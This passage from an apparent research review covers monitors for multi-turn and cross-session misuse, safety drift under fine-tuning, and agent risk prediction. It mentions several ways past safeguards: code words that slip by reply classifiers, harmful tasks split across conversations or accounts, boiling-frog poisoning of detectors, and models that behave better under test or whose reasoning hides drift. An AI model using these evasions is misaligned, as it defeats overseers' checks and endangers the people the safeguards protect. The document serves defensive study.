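Guida and colleagues compared this system with two monitors that reduce a conversation to one risk score. The first is based on *THRD* (2026), which combines risk scores for individual turns with a judgment of the whole history and a check on earlier replies. Their version adds up per-turn risk, gives less weight to older turns and leaves out the reply check. The second rescores the whole conversation at each turn. The table shows attack success rates on 50 human-written conversations from MHJ, along with mistaken refusals of harmless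 prompts that sound dangerous.

| Monitor | Attack success | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0% |
| Rescoring the whole conversation | 50% | 14% |
| Accumulated per-turn risk | 40% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian, checking single messages | 26% | 21% |
| Cognitive Firewall | 14% | 8% |

Both monitors that produce a single score did worse than a good per-message classifier, so considering more of the conversation does not make up for weak judgments. However, the comparison favors the Cognitive Firewall because Guida and colleagues wrote its instructions while looking at some of the test conversations and set the two competing monitors' constants by hand without tuning them. With only 50 attacks, the Cognitive Firewall's lead over Granite Guardian could also be due to chance. The system needs three or four model calls per turn, and Guida and colleagues did not measure how often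 it interrupts harmless multi-turn conversations.

### When should a reader intervene?

THRD checks a reply only after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Turn Too Late* that checking after delivery can be too late, because the reply itself may complete the harmful instructions. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the proposed reply before the reply is sent.

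TurnGate is designed to block at the first turn where the history, the new question and the proposed reply together contain enough information to achieve the harmful goal. Blocking earlier would interrupt people who may just be curious, and blocking later would be useless. A monitor that reads only the user's questions can't locate this turn, because the danger depends on whether the model replies with working details or only in general terms.

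To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues created 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, using similar technical language in both. They marked the turn at which each harmful conversation became sufficient to enable harm. They then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to reward blocks at the right turn and penalize blocks that came early, came late or stopped a harmless conversation.

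Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects attacks substantially better than existing monitors and causes few mistaken refusals. Their labels come from an evaluator that was given the attacker's goal, whereas TurnGate has to infer it. Because TurnGate checks complete replies, users cannot read an answer while the model is still writing it.

A monitor can identify most attacks but raise the alarm at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations, including a sequential monitor, on harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests to an agent. An alarm counted only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall goal.

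Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless runs well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but all 17 configurations did poorly on timing. Detection rates alone therefore make monitors look better than they are. *SoK* (Li et al.) recommends also reporting how much of a conversation a monitor reads and when the harmful goal first becomes identifiable.

### What it costs to check every exchange

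Anthropic's experience shows that reading replies in context can take little enough compute to be practical. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. Attackers could get past the reply classifier by getting the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, because the reply looked harmless by itself.

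In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in its conversational context as the model writes it. This took 50% more compute than the earlier system. To reduce that, they screened all traffic with a smaller classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to a larger one. The final version screens with a probe on the main model's activations, which takes little compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

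Paid testers looked for methods that would reliably extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a method counts as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Cost relative to earlier system | Serious methods found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
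| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found too few serious methods against each newer system to rank the systems. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, so finding two is only weak evidence that it was better. Across all three newer systems, they found eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier rate, which is stronger evidence of improvement. However, the target questions and payments changed between some of the tests, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report separate results for gradual escalation.

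The probe also accumulates evidence by averaging its scores over recent tokens, so one unusually high score does not stop a reply. Because the average gives little weight to older tokens, a long harmless opening does not hide later harm as it would in an average over the whole text.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations. Of a million conversations, 100 would be attacks and 999,900 would be harmless. The monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

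In general, if π is the share of conversations that are attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The next table applies this formula to several monitors, using the same assumed rate of one attack in 10,000 conversations. The true rate is unknown and probably varies widely between services.

| Monitor | Correct alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
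|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Peak + Accumulation | 91 | 12,000 | 0.75% |
| SafeDream on XGuard-Train | 89 | 79,000 | 0.11% |
| 90% detection, 0.05% false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up a far larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. Corll reports that 81.5% of the Peak + Accumulation filter's alarms were correct, in a test where 5.5% of conversations were attacks. Pramod and colleagues avoid measures that depend on the share of attacks and instead report detection with the false-alarm rate limited to 10%. At that rate, even a monitor that caught every attack would be right in only one of every thousand alarms under the same assumption.

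The rates also have to apply to whole conversations, because a reader that judges a conversation again after every message can make a mistake each time. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn, it would flag 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations.

For half the alarms in this example to be real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%. Using an alarm only to trigger a second check makes this share easier to reach. If two monitors each caught 90% of attacks, had a 1% false-alarm rate and made independent errors, they would jointly flag 81 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations per million. Almost half of these joint alarms would be real, but the pair would miss 19 attacks, compared with 10 for a single monitor.

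In practice, a harmless conversation that sets off one monitor, such as a chemistry student's questions about a toxic compound, is likely to set off the other too. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than scores from two separate classifiers, so the probe adds more new information than a second classifier would. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it may not apply to false alarms, which come from harmless conversations. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

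## How can slow change in weights and long-running agents be measured?

Slow change is easiest to see against a fixed reference, such as the original model or the start of an agent's run. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can approve every update while the total loss of safety keeps growing, as the SafeAnchor results showed. A fixed reference shows how far a model has moved, but developers need more evidence to tell whether the change is harmful. Some slow attacks also leave no clear sign in any single conversation or account.

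### Ten small losses

Suppose a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, and its developer rejects any update that lowers this rate by more than 2 percentage points. If ten updates in a row each lower it by 1.5 points, the developer accepts all ten, and the refusal rate falls to 80%.

| Update | Refusal rate | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | – | – |
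| 1 | 93.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 92.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 80.0% | 1.5 | 15.0 |

Every update passes, but the model ends up 15 points below where it started. If the developer had applied the same limit to the total loss since the original model, the second update would have failed. In SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues check against a fixed reference of this kind, measured on 200 harmful requests that they keep out of the training data.

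An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If an update makes a model answer 3% of requests that it used to refuse, and refuse another 3% that it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting every request whose outcome changes between consecutive versions:

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are broad categories such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In the example, *D* would be 6%. An answer that becomes more harmful still counts as an answer, so the measure misses the change, and *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well.

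To measure the total change over many updates, the developer has to compare the final model directly with the original. Adding up *D* for each update can overstate the change, because a later update can undo an earlier one. Ten updates that each change 2% of outcomes could leave the final model different from the original on anywhere from 0% to 20% of requests.

A developer may need a new reference, for instance after deliberately changing what the model should refuse. Without a check, each new reference could be slightly worse than the last, and the old problem would return. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a "bridge test", which compares the new reference with the old one on the same measure and the same kind of requests. The losses allowed at each replacement add up, so frequent replacements can still lead to a large total loss,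 but that total has a known limit.

### Boiling-frog poisoning

An early example of how a moving baseline can fail comes from computer security. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learned the normal traffic patterns of a large computer network and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's data, leaving out anything it had flagged.

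An attacker planning to flood a target could first send slowly growing amounts of extra traffic along the same route. The detector accepted most of it, retrained on it, and came to treat more of it as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues called this a boiling-frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water.

Before any poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. After traffic on the attacked links had grown by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed 50%, and with growth of 15% a week it missed more than 70%. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic.

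Poisoning the detector in steps may not have reduced the total extra traffic needed by much. An attacker working in a single week had to raise average traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half of all attacks. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks compounds to about 16%. The comparison is rough because the one-week tests used real traffic and the longer ones used simulated traffic, but it suggests that going slowly helped the attacker mainly by making each step look ordinary.

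Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the longer tests because real traffic varied too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. They note that a detector in these conditions can't distinguish harmless change from poisoning. A fixed baseline would also have become outdated. Refusal tests have an advantage because the right response to a request for help building a bomb changes much less than network traffic does.

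Developers can also make a moving baseline harder to shift. Rubinstein and colleagues did this by using statistics based on medians, which are less sensitive to extreme data than averages are. Some detectors resist slow poisoning without this change. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors that keep learning as they monitor industrial control systems, and found that attackers could not teach them to accept large attacks without setting off an alarm.

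The speed of a change can matter even without an attacker. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually distorted the sensor readings of simulated robots that monitored themselves for anomalies. Below a certain amount of drift, the monitors treated the distortion as normal variation, and above that amount they detected it quickly. In the most fragile settings, the robots failed before any monitor raised an alarm. These were small control systems, so the thresholds don't carry over to language models.

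### How small a change can a test detect?

A loss of 1.5 points is also hard to measure, because chance and judging errors usually make results differ between two tests of an unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test with an estimate of its own error. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down.

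The test has three sets of questions. The first measures self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. The second measures whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. The first two sets have 30 questions each, worded in six ways. The third contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and Kaplan compares the share of aligned answers between two versions of a model.

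Kaplan calibrated the test in two ways. First, he asked each model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, so any difference was noise. Across 40 models and settings, the test wrongly indicated a change twice for self-interest, once for accepting oversight and never for harmful requests. These 3 false alarms in 120 comparisons are fewer than the roughly 6 expected by chance.

He then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning copies of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He trained every copy on 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice.

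For self-interest, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points on Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points on Llama and on Qwen without reasoning, whose answers varied more. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models and very little from the judge, so asking more questions would help more than finding a better judge.

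A fixed reference also makes slow change detectable with fewer questions, because the change accumulates. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. At the noise levels Kaplan measured, detecting a 1.5-point fall in refusals between two consecutive versions would take roughly 1,900 to 8,400 harmful requests, while detecting the 15-point fall since the original version would take about 20 to 85.

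A saved score from the original model is not quite enough for this comparison, because when Kaplan ran the same unmodified Qwen on different servers, the results varied by up to about 3 points. So he recommends running both versions on the same server, which requires keeping the original model. People who use a model through a company's interface often can't do that. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

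An overall score can also hide a change in one tendency. In a preliminary test of seven tendencies, harmful training lowered Qwen's average by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, but its self-interest score fell by about 18.

### When reasoning hides the change

The most surprising result came from Qwen, which can reason before it answers. The table shows how its self-interest score changed, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice, as the share of harmful advice in its training grew. The last column shows how far Qwen's activations shifted along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the shift produced by training only on harmful advice.

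| Harmful share of training | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until harmful advice made up 90% of its training data, but with reasoning off, the same weights already showed a 30-point loss at 75%. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the model had finished, hid most of the change at 75%. A developer who tested only the default setting could therefore approve a model that becomes much less safe when someone turns its reasoning off to save money.

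The reasoning did not seem to conceal bad intentions, since at 75% it was aligned about as often as the answers. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence.

Kaplan also used the test to look for drift within a conversation. He placed 100 medical exchanges before each question, all written as though Qwen had given harmful advice. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score when the exchanges showed correct advice. However, Qwen left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, which never happened after correct advice. He ran this experiment only with reasoning on, so it can't rule out a hidden effect like the one in the table.

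All of Kaplan's questions are in chat form, and chat tests can miss problems in agents. He cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

The test has not yet been tried on the slow change it is meant to detect. For each level of harmful advice, Kaplan did a separate training run from the same starting model, rather than updating one model in small steps. He tested only two small models. Other AI models rated his questions as very likely to come from a test, and a model that deliberately behaved better during tests could defeat this method.

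### Legitimate changes also move a model

Distance from the original model does not measure harm. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model to answer questions about drug doses that the original refused, which would lower its refusal rate for a good reason. *RADE* likewise treats a changed outcome as something to inspect, because an update can improve outcomes.

Internal readings have the same limitation. Training Qwen on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking reading by about twice the further shift that harmful advice added, but the correct advice did not make its behavior more self-interested. Someone who looked only at the distance from the original model could easily have mistaken harmless training for a serious problem.

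To separate the effect of questionable data from the side effects of harmless training, Kaplan recommends training one copy with the questionable data and another without it, then testing both alongside the original. Comparing the two copies shows the effect of the questionable data, and comparing each with the original shows the total change, including any side effects. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points on Llama and by 31 points on Qwen with reasoning off. Comparing only the two trained copies would have missed this loss.

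### Predicting where an agent's run will end

A long-running agent's weights usually stay fixed, so its behavior is naturally compared with the start of the run. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, track what an agent has done since then. In their example, an agent reads customer records, saves them to a file, and emails a summary that includes private data. Each action might look acceptable by itself, but together they leak the data.

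The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only stay the same or rise, so a long series of harmless steps can't erase an earlier risk. Fixed rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Violated is an absorbing state, so a run that reaches it can never leave.

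Dhodapkar and Pishori treat each run as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another level depends only on the current one. They estimated these chances from recorded runs. From the mild level, an agent had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated, and a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. Elevated runs had a 7% chance of a violation at each step. The chance that a mild run reaches a violation within two steps is therefore

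0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 24%

Extending the calculation to five steps gives about 46%. If the chance within five steps exceeds 85%, Dhodapkar and Pishori call the level a point of no return. They found such points in only one of four types of task:

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
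| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% |

The monitor uses separate estimates for each type of task and raises an alarm when the predicted risk passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each action separately detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Giving this model the last three actions raised those rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

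However, most of the monitor's success could come from identifying the type of task. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before the agent did anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Those rates are almost identical to the monitor's. The monitor would be more useful if it could separate safe from unsafe data-handling runs, but the predicted risk in those tasks was similar at every level.

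The definition of a violation may also be too broad. Any irreversible network action, such as sending an email, counts as a violation if it follows access to sensitive data, regardless of what the email says. An agent that removed the private details before sending would still count as having leaked them. This could help explain why every communication run ended in a violation, and why runs so often reached a "point of no return" in tasks that required sending something.

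Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent would eventually violate safety if it ran forever. This result follows largely from the design of their model, which lets risk build up and has no state for finishing a task safely. They acknowledge that real agents finish their work and stop.

The runs are a limited guide to real deployments. They come from 40 simulated tasks, nearly all carried out by Claude Sonnet, and averaged 8.3 steps, with a maximum of 25. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each task several times and divided the runs at random within each task type, so they probably trained and tested the monitor on different runs of the same tasks. The monitor might do worse on new tasks or over several days of work.

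### How much a monitor needs to see

Even a good measure can't detect a pattern that extends beyond the records it covers. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that see one turn, one session or several linked sessions. Together with changes in weights, this gives four cases:

| Where the change builds up | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| In one conversation or agent run | The full history, including the original instructions |
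| Over several sessions of one user or agent | Linked sessions and any stored memory |
| Across several accounts | Evidence that connects the accounts |
| In a model's weights | The original model and a fixed set of tests |

Someone can divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and make them in separate conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that this can be an effective way to misuse models, and they consider monitors that remember earlier requests a promising defense. A monitor that starts afresh with every conversation can't combine evidence across them, however well it judges each one.

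Chu's review found no tests for this kind of threat, but some have recently appeared. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced a benchmark that covers 26 types of attack and includes 12 scenarios in which no single session looks harmful.

Linking the sessions of one signed-in user is technically simple, but a person can open several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses misuse spread over many accounts on a service with tens of thousands of users. A monitor for such misuse needs to look for related activity across all accounts, which means processing the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

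Related activity doesn't prove that people are working together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the same set of requests could come from a group that shares its answers outside the service or from several independent users. Students working on the same chemistry assignment, for example, might ask related questions from different accounts. Because real attacks are rare, many of the groups a monitor flags could be innocent.

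Stronger identity checks would make it easier to tell whether different accounts belong to different people. But the service would know more about who asked what, including questions about health or legal trouble, and people who couldn't or wouldn't prove their identity might lose access. Storing a short risk note instead of the full conversation would reveal less, but it would give a reviewer less evidence for correcting a false alarm.
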